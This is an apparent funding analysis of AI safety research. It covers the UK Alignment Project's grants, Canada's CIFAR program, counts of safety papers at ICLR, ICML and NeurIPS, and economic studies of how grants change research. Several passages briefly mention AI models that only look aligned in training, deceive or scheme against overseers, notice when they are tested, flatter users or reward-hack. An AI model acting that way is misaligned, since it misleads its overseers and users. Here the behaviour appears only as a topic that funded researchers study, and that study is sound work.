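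Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs at two of the richest universities in the world, so they could have studied this without AISI's money. Economists also have ordinary reasons to study AI agents that buy, sell and bid, and some of the work on users' preferences might well have appeared anyway. Bergemann and Morris would have been less likely to study how to control a system that may be working against its owner if nobody had suggested it. AISI probably steered them towards that question, and its invitation may have influenced them more than the amount of money did.

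The other project is about optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. Training is like a ball rolling through hilly country, where height represents error. With an ordinary optimizer, the ball loses energy and settles in one of many valleys, and it is hard to predict which. Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball keeps its energy and continues moving. Its behavior follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to be in any region.

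This matters for alignment because two valleys can be equally deep even though the model in one does what its developers want and the model in the other has only learned to look good in training. If developers knew that training would end in the bad valley 70% of the time, they could change the training until the odds improved. Silverstein and her Stanford colleague Surya Ganguli will try the method at a larger scale and test whether it can steer training toward complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. The steering looks like the hardest part, since developers could know the odds of each valley without knowing which one holds the aligned model.

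Silverstein and De Luca had already invented the optimizer, and a better one is useful to anyone who trains AI, so its development probably didn't depend on AISI. The project will also test a change to the design of language models that might speed up training and improve performance. A critic could object, as critics of the Princeton benchmark did, that safety money is advancing AI capabilities.

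Ganguli wasn't a complete newcomer either. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists him among the researchers who shared $16.6 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2022. His share was for interpretability. If that grant first interested him in alignment, AISI is now benefiting from another funder's influence on his research. Without AISI, the optimizer would probably still exist, but perhaps nobody would have tested whether it favors aligned models.

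### Other winners

Some of the other awards added researchers to labs that already worked on safety. The ELLIS Institute (2026) reports that its grant will pay five people to work full time for two years on models that can tell when someone is testing them. All three researchers in charge already led safety or security groups. They would have stayed in the field without the grant, so it probably mainly affects the size of the project.

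Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying language model failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute to which she belongs. If a model passes *n* random tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. Statisticians have methods for estimating such small probabilities from less data, and Jiang will adapt them to language models. Companies also want to know how often their products fail, so she might have found another funder.

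Yonatan Kahn's project at the University of Toronto is probably the furthest from alignment. Kahn will use simulated particle physics data to study how AI systems learn and scale (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Because he generates the data himself, he knows exactly what structure a model should find in it. This could support better theories of training, but many physicists and machine learning researchers want such theories for their own sake.

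### Company money in a public fund

The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million in February 2026 with new money from OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and others. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's contribution as $7.5 million, or £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million of computing credits, and Anthropic had backed the fund since its launch. Private investors can also buy stakes in companies that apply, while universities receive ordinary grants.

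OpenAI argues that companies have an advantage in research that needs the largest models and a lot of computing power, but not in many other kinds. It wants outsiders to develop theories that would still matter if today's methods stop working. This partly answers Schmidt Sciences' complaint that companies neglect research whose benefits they would have to share, although the $7.5 million gift is small for OpenAI. The company also got good publicity, since the British government announced the gift at an international AI summit.

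A company that funds research on its own products might favor projects that won't embarrass it. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are selected and only lets AISI fund more of those it has already vetted. Applicants had submitted their full proposals four months before the announcement, which supports this claim. A Selection Board, rather than OpenAI, makes the funding decisions, and the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant.

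The fund's general rules are looser and allow each member of the coalition to score applications by its own criteria. A company could in principle decline to pay for a project it disliked while AISI or another backer paid for it. The company would then influence only the use of its own money, unless the other backers had run out of money. It could also influence research indirectly if professors avoid topics they expect a backer to dislike, and no selection rule can prevent that.

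Some of the fund's advisers, like the companies, have an interest in the outcome. The advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, which received an award, and Zico Kolter, whom Schmidt Sciences identifies as one of its own grantees. The advisers guide the fund's research focus, and AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first review of proposals onward. LawZero's award is therefore not evidence of favoritism, but such overlaps are common in small fields.

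### What the rejected applications show

AISI turned down about 740 applications, about 700 of them at the expression-of-interest stage and 41 after shortlisting. The 41 shortlisted applicants are the better evidence of demand for good alignment research, and funding their projects at the average award would have cost about £18 million. Funding all 740 applications would have cost around £333 million, twelve times the size of the fund, but that figure overstates demand because an expression of interest takes little effort, one person could submit several, and most of the 740 did not get past that stage.

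The later funding also suggests that AISI had more good projects than its original £15 million could cover. That sum would have paid for 33 awards of average size. The additional £12 million paid for about 27 more, some of which AISI would presumably have had to reject without it.

However, research may still be done after a funder rejects the proposal. If Haas sends the same proposal to AISI, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and one of them accepts it, the other two record rejections even though the research goes ahead. AISI encouraged applicants rejected by its two earlier grant schemes to apply to the Alignment Project, and it accepts revised proposals in later rounds. It also allows applicants to combine its money with other grants. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, credits both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. A rejected professor with a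 student on a university fellowship might do a smaller version of the project without outside money.

AISI could find out what happened to rejected projects by following up the applicants. It already has a dated record of what each one planned to deliver. Two or three years after the decision, someone could remove the acknowledgments from the applicants' later papers and code, so that reviewers wouldn't know who had won funding. The reviewers would compare this work with the original plans and judge whether each team had done its project fully, partly or not at all. A separate researcher would then record who had paid for the work.

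Suppose that 80% of the 60 winners finish their projects, and that 30% of the 41 losing finalists finish theirs anyway. The grants would appear to have raised the completion rate by 50 percentage points, give or take 17 with groups this small. About five-eighths of the winners' completed projects would then be work that would not have been done without the grants. Now suppose that another safety funder paid for two-thirds of the projects that the losing finalists completed. Only 10% of all the losing finalists would then have finished without safety money. AISI could regard three-eighths of its completed projects as work it would have got for free, but for safety funders as a group the share might be as low as one-eighth.

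The comparison would probably overstate the effect of AISI's funding, because the panel rejected the finalists it thought weaker, and those teams might have finished fewer projects even with the money. AISI could reduce this bias by comparing only the teams just above and just below the cutoff, or remove it by choosing among borderline proposals at random. It should not rely on asking rejected teams whether they gave up, because any team hoping for a grant in the next round has a reason to say yes. Some of the funded projects will run for two years, so a complete follow-up would not be possible before 2028.

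### The second round

In February 2026, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same date. But AISI now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. The page gives no reason for the change.

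A foundation that had planned its own 2026 grants around the second round would have left a funding gap. It could reasonably treat the first 60 projects as free, because AISI had already committed the money, but its only evidence for the next 60 was a press release. The change also matters to the winners, because a professor who hires a researcher on a one-year grant needs to know whether there will be more funding to apply for when it ends.

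### Canada's program

Part of the Alignment Project's money came from Canada, which set up its own AI safety institute and chose CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, to run the institute's research program. CIFAR reserved its contribution of up to C$1 million for Canadian research, so the source of this money is clear even though it is pooled. The research program CIFAR runs has C$27 million in total (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

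| Award | Announced | Projects | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst grants, first group | June 2025 | 10 | $100,000 each |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | $700,000 each |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | 4 | $165,000 each for one year |
| Catalyst grants, second group | March 2026 | 8 | Over $1 million in total |

These awards total at least $4 million, most of which goes to universities. Little of the money is for alignment in the sense that matters to Coefficient Giving, because the program's directors decided to start with current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that AI will threaten humanity's survival. The two Solution Networks deal with bias against dialects and fake evidence in court, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. The second group of Catalyst grants went to projects in the social sciences and humanities. In one,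 described in Davidson's *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (2026), economists and computer scientists at Waterloo and Cornell will study how groups could vote on a model's behavior without rewarding people who misstate their preferences. This work is close to Bergemann and Morris's field, but the program that funded it has a different motive.

The first group has more alignment research. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists Gillian Hadfield's work on using debate to improve AI agents' reasoning about social norms and Bengio's work on finding the hidden reasons behind a model's answers. All ten projects include at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher whom CIFAR already supported. The program therefore did little to find new professors, but each grant can support up to two postdoctoral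 researchers, who may be new to the subject.

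## Who stands behind the safety papers at machine learning conferences

Most of the students and postdocs on these grants will try to publish at machine learning conferences, and so will many people without safety funding. A count from 2026 gives a rough idea of each group's size. It covers the 55,794 papers that three leading conferences have accepted since 2019: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Safety papers were rare there until 2023 and are now common. About five in six of the safety papers from 2026 had no visible connection to any safety organization or funder that the compilers looked for.

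### How the count works

The compilers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read every paper's title and abstract and sort the papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class, which covered research on misalignment and the risks of frontier models, received 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
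|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences grew a lot, but that explains little of the rise. If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2019 level, the 2026 conferences would have had about 40 safety papers instead of 999.

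The definition probably exaggerates the trend, because a class built around frontier models fits the research of 2026 better than that of 2019, when few labs studied large language models. Authors' vocabulary may also have changed. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so a lab could relabel a paper as safety research by adding a sentence about misalignment to the abstract, even if no funder had asked for it.

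Safety papers are a small minority, so even a low error rate matters. If the model misclassified 1% of the other roughly 53,500 papers as safety papers, it would add about 535, nearly a quarter of the safety total. The compilers adjusted their instructions to make the boundary fairer and published the model's reasoning for each paper, but they concede that the boundary is fuzzy.

### What counts as a backer

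The compilers listed safety organizations, training programs and funders, then searched for these names on each safety paper's first page and in its acknowledgments. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a backer from the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve had one, or 16%. The number of papers with a backer grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. Over all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a connection to the list. If the compilers applied the same test throughout, about a third of the papers before 2026 had such a connection, so the share has roughly halved.

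Safety-motivated funding did not produce all 150 papers. The list includes AI companies, and over all years Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, so most of the time its staff were helping with someone else's project. The list also includes Mila, an academic institute in Montreal whose members study all kinds of machine learning. Mila led 46 papers by this count, though the compilers say they were lax in crediting it.

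MATS, the training program, leads the ranking with 48 papers. The compilers credit such programs even if a paper names them only in the acknowledgments. That makes sense here because Open Philanthropy has helped fund MATS, and a paper by a MATS fellow may not mention the foundation.

Direct credits to funders are much rarer. Acknowledgments mention Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Future of Life Institute in 8, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, in 10. These add up to at most 138 papers, or 6% of the total, compared with 26% that have any connection to the list. The share that safety-motivated funding paid for is probably between those figures, unless the search missed a lot.

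The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, for example when authors thank a mentor deep in an appendix. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 count of papers with a backer from 150 to about 167. Even if a quarter of the year's safety papers were also misclassified, and none of those had a backer, the share with a backer would still be only 23% (167 of about 716).

Funders missing from the list could matter more. The published results give figures for the three philanthropies above but none for Schmidt Sciences, the NSF's safety program or the national institutes. Open Philanthropy has about ten times as many credits as any other philanthropy, so Schmidt Sciences was either missing from the list or credited in about a dozen papers at most. It was probably missing, since it had announced 27 projects by February 2025, many of them in labs that publish often.

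Open Philanthropy's 120 papers may include some from the NSF program, because its grantees had to acknowledge Open Philanthropy. Among the national institutes' programs, the UK's Alignment Project announced its winners in February 2026, too late to have funded many of that year's papers. If the missing funders together had backed another 100 papers in 2026, the share with a backer would rise to 28%.

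Papers without a safety funder usually have some other funder. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) acknowledges the Flemish government, the European Research Council, two NSF grants, an Apple fellowship for one author, and OpenAI credits for experiments. Public science agencies on two continents paid for this alignment research without a program aimed at catastrophic risk. The OpenAI credits alone might connect a paper like this to the list, which is another reason not to read every connection as safety funding.

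### How many came from universities

The published results don't separate universities from everyone else. The list covers safety organizations, so it leaves out computer science departments and many companies. The 804 papers in 2026 without a listed backer therefore include some by company researchers.

Most of the papers without a backer probably still came from universities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 795 safety and reliability papers from six leading American universities and 383 from five leading AI companies. Three of those companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, are on the conference count's list of backers, so universities' share of the papers without a backer should be higher than the two-thirds in this sample.

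An author's affiliation can also hide who funded the work. *What holds AI safety together?*, written by social science students, mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers hand-picked to represent the field's canon. Elite universities were at the center of the network, while the AI companies were more insular. But one commenter pointed out that nonprofit training programs borrow mentors from other institutions, and the students agreed that fellows might list their graduate department as their affiliation. A MATS project that Open Philanthropy paid for could then look like free academic research. A count of university papers that ignores such cases will exaggerate what universities do without safety money.

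### Plenty of interpretability, hardly any control

The language model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. The table shows ten of them, and the remaining 166 papers fall under the other seven.

| Subject | What it covers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Training models to do what people want | 457 | 20% |
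| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to fool a model | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their failures | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Protections against harmful use | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems too capable to check directly | 164 | 7% |
| Monitoring | Watching models for bad behavior in use | 53 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead the people in charge of them | 34 | 1% |
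| Control | Staying safe even if a model is working against its overseers | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | Building misaligned models on purpose to study them | 5 | 0.2% |

The five largest subjects account for 81% of the papers. Four of them have obvious commercial uses, since a company with a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and withstand attacks. The commercial value of the fifth, interpretability, is less clear.

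Scheming, control and model organisms together account for 48 papers, or 2%. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, because each paper gets only one subject and a deceptive model built for research could go under scheming or model organisms. Adding the monitoring papers brings the total to only 101. Model organisms have just five papers in almost eight years, so academia was not exploring them much at these conferences. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) nevertheless lists them among the approaches that academia and civil society were exploring but leading companies had not published on.

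Control evaluations, by contrast, were among the topics Open Philanthropy starred in its 2025 call. Few projects from that call could have reached a conference by mid-2026, so the number of control papers may soon rise. If it does, safety-motivated funding will be a likely cause.

### What the proceedings leave out

Much research on control and deception never goes to a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside academia why they don't publish in the usual places. They said that the people they want to reach already work with them, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they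 are too busy.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety. To assemble 1,780 safety papers, they had to add papers and preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers to a collection of peer-reviewed work. The conference count also excludes workshops, where students often present early results, and the 70% to 80% of submissions that the conferences reject.

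These omissions affect nonprofits more than universities. A nonprofit can just put its results on a website, but doctoral students and young professors need conference papers to get jobs and tenure. If many university labs were studying control, more than nine papers should have reached the main conferences. The low number is therefore better evidence about universities than about the field as a whole.

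But academics also publish elsewhere. Most of the NSF program's investigators work in fields, such as control theory, that have their own conferences, and language researchers have several more. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 12 conferences, including the main ones on language, a general AI conference and one on security. Using keywords and then a language model, it found 2,874 papers purely about safety from 2020 to 2025, even without the 2025 ICML and NeurIPS. The three-conference count for the same period is 1,320, with those two meetings included.

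The omissions also distort the share of papers with a backer. The missing blog posts mostly come from people with safety funding, so counting them would raise the share. Counting more conferences on language or control engineering would probably lower it.

### A hundred times as many papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which works with analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has published a far larger estimate. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO's newer data lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. The conference count for those six years is 585, about a hundredth of that total.

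Part of the gap exists because ETO searches English-language research from all over the world, not just three selective conferences. The rest comes from ETO's definition of safety research, which includes any work that helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. This covers bias, explainability, testing and user training as well as alignment. CSET staff labeled sample articles by this definition, and ETO built a classifier to imitate their judgments. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives.

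Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI. They kept those with at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "testing" and "privacy", which removed about half. A language model then rejected about two-thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178. Their definition of alignment includes making AI functional and helpful, so it covers a good deal of ordinary product development.

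| Count | Papers searched | Years | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research in English | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 at 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Three-conference count | 55,794 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI from 11 institutions | January 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

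ETO counts the most safety papers but reports the smallest share, because it compares them with AI research of every kind, including nearly 200,000 articles on medicine. Safety makes up a fiftieth or an eighth of the research, depending on the count.

The three definitions would classify Professor Haas's work differently. ETO would count her papers on noisy pictures, since it explicitly includes problems with noisy data. The conference count would probably put them under reliability rather than safety, and Strauss and colleagues would exclude them because they aren't about generative AI. If she studied racial bias in a chatbot's hiring advice, both ETO and Strauss and colleagues would count the paper, but the conference count would put it under ethics. Only her study of whether language models conceal what they know would qualify as safety under all three definitions.

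So the broader the definition, the more free research universities seem to provide. The ten most prolific companies in ETO's data appear on at most 1,787 of its roughly 56,000 articles, about 3%. Safety philanthropies can't have paid for more than a small fraction of the rest, so by this definition universities do most safety research without them. That count is of little use to a funder worried about models that deceive their overseers, because most of the articles concern something else. The 48 papers on scheming, control and model organisms are a better place for that funder to start, but the published totals don't show how many of them had a backer.

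### What academics say about their motives

In early 2022, before ChatGPT, an interviewer spoke to 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive.

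The others mostly had different priorities or thought they were a poor fit. Some said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Soon anyone could find examples in language models, such as a chatbot flattering its user or complying with a jailbreak. Safety's share of accepted papers had its largest increase up to then in 2024, about when research begun after ChatGPT's release would have reached the conferences. The timing fits the idea that alignment became easier to study, whether or not academics became more worried.

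A small survey from early 2021 also suggests that money was not the main obstacle, though only about 30 academics answered. Among people already interested in AI safety, academics were less concerned about funding than people in industry were. They were more interested in reading lists and project ideas.

More recent surveys don't suggest that fear of catastrophe is widespread among AI researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 of them for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Karanam, a member of the team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the results suggest they are not. In a survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two results are compatible, because people can think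 a risk deserves attention without being worried about it themselves. Most of the 111 would also have found it hard to plan research on instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, because only 21% had heard of it.

Neither survey singled out people who write safety papers, who may well be more worried than their colleagues, and some may hide their worry. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about self-improving AI with researchers at universities and leading AI companies. Everyone from the companies had thought about the subject and said it was regularly discussed at work. Academics had often given it little thought, and they described a culture in which peer reviewers reward skepticism. One participant said academics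 feel they can't talk about it without risking their funding.

This fear would have the opposite effect to relabelling. A professor who depends on ordinary grants might study deception in language models and call it reliability. The language model that sorted the conference papers would then probably leave her paper out of the safety class, and the count would miss some of the most useful free research.

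### Fashion, jobs and easy experiments

Krueger told Transformer that until recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. One branch of her field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. In a 2024 paper, she and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that language researchers were taking it up because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza.

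Safety funders are partly responsible for this fashion. Applications to MATS have grown about 20-fold in three years, and MATS accepts only a small fraction. Some of the rejected applicants presumably go on to ordinary doctoral programs and look for an adviser who works on alignment. If a professor takes up the subject because the best applicants ask for it, the resulting paper may credit only the university and the NSF. That paper is induced output, but it would be counted among those without a safety backer, and nobody knows how many of the 804 are like this.

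The popularity of safety research can also lower its quality. A newcomer to the field had a language model summarize close to 4,000 safety papers and thought most were not substantive. The newcomer believed that the great majority of authors wanted novel, citable work that would lead to good jobs. This is one reader's impression, but academic careers depend on publications, and many safety papers are now easy to publish.

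Companies have added a more lasting reason to study some of these subjects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, grew out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Preprints on it rose from about 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A doctoral student who works on RLHF learns a skill that AI companies pay well for, and Strauss and colleagues note that academic experts constantly move to company labs and back. Safety makes up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities', adjusted for each institution's share of the authors, so students can see that employers value it.

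However, universities don't automatically study what companies neglect. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on persuasion, addictive design, sycophancy and reward hacking, problems that may come to light only after a product is in use. They found the equivalent of 6 company papers and 16 university papers in more than five years. Universities had published over twice as many generative AI papers in total, so these problems made up about the same small share of each group's papers. One reason may be that only the companies have data on how people use their products.

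Experiments on language models are also cheap compared with training one. A student can download an open model and study its internal activity, or pay a company for access and try a thousand jailbreaks. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, researchers published more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024, and annual output grew about tenfold. Safety papers at the three conferences grew 41-fold over the same years, but from only nine. The comparison is therefore loose, though it suggests that the general growth in language model research explains only part of the increase.

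Academics tend toward questions they can study with small or older models, because those are easier to access. Krueger says many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced systems. Interpretability is better suited to universities because its methods can be tested on models that fit on a few processors, which may help explain why it is the largest subject at the conferences. Interest in it may also be more likely to fade than interest in alignment training, which companies need for their products. Google DeepMind has already pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, and students who hoped for careers in it may start choosing other subjects.

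## What a grant changes in a professor's research, and how the programs compare

Counting safety papers by funder can't show what researchers would have written without the money. Economists have studied this question mostly in medicine, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps records of both rejected and funded applications. Their results suggest that a single grant adds much less research than its size implies, and that moving an established scientist to a new topic takes a lot of money. Alignment labs work differently from biomedical ones, so the numbers may not apply to them, but the reasons behind the numbers help explain what the four funders have achieved.

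### One extra paper in five years

People who win grants publish more than people who don't, but they probably would have anyway, because reviewers choose the stronger applicants. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) dealt with this problem by comparing NIH applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cutoff. NIH reviewers score each proposal, and the agency mostly funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. Proposals just above the cutoff are nearly the same quality as those just below it, so if the two groups of applicants differ in later output, the money is the likely cause.

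The agency sometimes skips a proposal above the line or funds one below it, and the economists had to adjust for that. Suppose crossing the line raises the chance of an award by 50 percentage points, and applicants just above it later publish half a paper more on average than those just below. Only half of the applicants just above the line got an award because they crossed it, so each of those awards added one paper on average.

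The study covered applications from 1980 to 2000 for the NIH's standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million. A typical applicant would have published around 14 papers over the next five years without the grant and around 15 with it, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren also studied NIH postdoctoral fellowships, which cost far less and also added about one paper in five years.

Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that losing applicants found money elsewhere, so the study largely compared labs that had an NIH grant with labs that had some other grant. Their result therefore measures what one funder adds when others can take its place, not how many papers $1.7 million of research produces. If all the funders had withdrawn at once, the losers' output would presumably have fallen much further.

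Grants can increase the number of papers researchers publish without improving their quality. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) examined education researchers before and after they won NSF grants. Their output rose in all four of the agency's education divisions, but the additional papers did not attract more citations on average or appear in more-cited journals. Benavente and colleagues (2012) also found that research grants in Chile increased the number of publications but not their quality.

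For a safety funder, however, the total number of papers is the wrong measure. Suppose Professor Haas writes ten papers on concealment in language models if she wins her $500,000, and ten on noisy pictures if she loses. A study that only counted her papers would find that the grant had no effect, although the foundation would have gained ten papers on the subject it cares about.

### The price of a new topic

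In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how money affects the direction of research by looking at NIH calls that set aside funds for particular topics. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, then checked who applied. His measure gives the most weight to terms that are rare in the literature but frequent in both texts. Two documents that keep mentioning the Zika virus probably concern the same problem, whereas unrelated documents may both mention patients.

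Scientists responded much more to the topic than to the money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers estimated that scientists would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. That is a small move. In Myers's example, the likely next projects for a researcher who has tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys include testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys and developing a way to monitor genetic changes in viruses. An earlier version of the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the cost of such a move as an extra $1 million a year.

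Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. If Haas has a 10% chance of winning $500,000 for another project on noisy pictures, her expected funding is $50,000. By Myers's estimate, a call one standard deviation further away would have to offer her an expected $200,000 to be equally attractive. A foundation could do that by offering $2 million at the same odds or $500,000 at a 40% chance. Applicants to the UK's Alignment Project had a less than 8% chance of winning a grant.

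The fourfold figure may be too high for an average topic. NIH staff told Myers that they often wrote calls to cover topics where the agency had no active grants, and scientists may have had good reasons to avoid those topics. Requests from Congress also influenced the choice of topics, possibly toward more promising science, which would push the estimate down. The calls also attracted more productive scientists, and Myers thinks this may more than offset the higher cost.

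If alignment researchers behave like this, a call for proposals will mostly attract people whose work is already close to its topic. This happened with the NSF's safety program, which asked for rigorous guarantees and attracted control engineers.

The Alignment Project recruited economists and physicists with grants averaging £450,000, but they didn't have to move far from their existing research. Bergemann and Morris are still working on mechanism design, and Silverstein is still developing her optimizer. AISI had divided alignment into questions that suited each discipline's tools, which is much cheaper than persuading an economist to take up interpretability. It also didn't need to persuade the average economist, because a public call can find the few who are already curious.

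### Whether grants attract other money

Economists have also studied whether public research money causes others to spend less. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses a quirk in NIH rules. Panels score proposals by scientific field, but the proposals compete for the budgets of institutes that each cover particular diseases. A good proposal on bacteria may therefore win or lose depending on what else is competing for the same institute's money that year, so some research areas get more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. Each additional $10 million led to between two and three more patents by companies, so public research doesn't seem to have merely replaced what the companies would have done.

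Patents measure companies' results, but a foundation would also want to know how research funding affects other funders' budgets. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016) compared funding sources across American university departments in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*. When federal funding of a field at a university rose by 1%, nonprofit funding rose by about 0.4% and industry funding by nearly 0.5%. This is crowding in, but the effect is smaller in dollars than the percentages suggest. If a field gets $10 million from federal agencies and $1 million from nonprofits, an extra $100,000 of federal money brings in about $4,000 from nonprofits.

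Popular subjects attract many kinds of funders at once, and the study's statistical methods may not fully separate that effect from crowding in. The study also measures how other funders respond to federal money, whereas Coefficient Giving needs to know how federal agencies respond to a foundation's money. Even if that response is positive for a whole field, it may be negative for one professor. If an NSF panel passed over Haas because of her grant and funded another alignment lab instead, she would lose money but alignment research as a whole would not.

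### Why machine learning labs may respond differently

The small effect that Jacob and Lefgren found depends on rejected applicants being able to get funding elsewhere. Researchers who study prompt injection can, because companies want the results. In 2019, people who wanted to study deceptive models had few alternatives to Open Philanthropy, so a rejection would probably have reduced their work in the field much more. They can apply to more funders now, but many of those are other safety funders.

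Switching topics may also be cheaper in machine learning than in biomedicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a professor who changes subject may need new equipment. Haas can use the same processors for pictures and for language models. She still has to learn a new literature and earn a reputation among new reviewers. The rapid growth of safety papers at the main conferences suggests that many people were willing to make a similar move, though some authors were new students with no old topic to give up.

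Access to computing could matter more than either. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. The typical respondent could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. If a foundation gives such a lab more processors, the lab may be able to run an experiment that it could not run with any number of additional students.

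But in a survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (*Resource Democratization*) found more concern about talent and data than about computing. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. The survey could miss projects that nobody considered, though, because researchers may choose projects that fit the machines they have and then report few difficulties with them.

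Studies of published papers don't settle the question either. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and found that those with more computing tended to get more citations. Good labs attract both computing and citations, so the computing may not cause the citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers on language processing and reached the conclusion in its title.

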